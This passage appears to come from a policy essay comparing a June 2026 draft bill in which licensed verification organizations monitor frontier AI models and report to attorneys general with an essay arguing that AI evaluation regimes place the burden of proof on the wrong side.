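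Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that two members of Congress released in June 2026. Under the draft, licensed verification organizations, which Fathom campaigns for, would monitor frontier models for catastrophic risk. If they found that a model violated the rules or posed an imminent threat, they would notify the US attorney general and the attorneys general of participating states, who could seek a court order or penalties. A university without a license would still have to persuade one of these organizations, or a prosecutor, to act on its findings.

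*Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* objects that all such schemes put the burden of proof on the wrong side, because a company can carry on until an outsider shows its model is dangerous. Drug companies have to show that a product is safe and effective before they sell it. The objection is strongest for catastrophic risks, where waiting for proof could be disastrous and where, as the essay notes, evaluators admit they can't establish that a system is safe. But even drug regulators need a way to deal with problems that appear after approval, so a duty to respond would be useful whichever side had the burden of proof before release.
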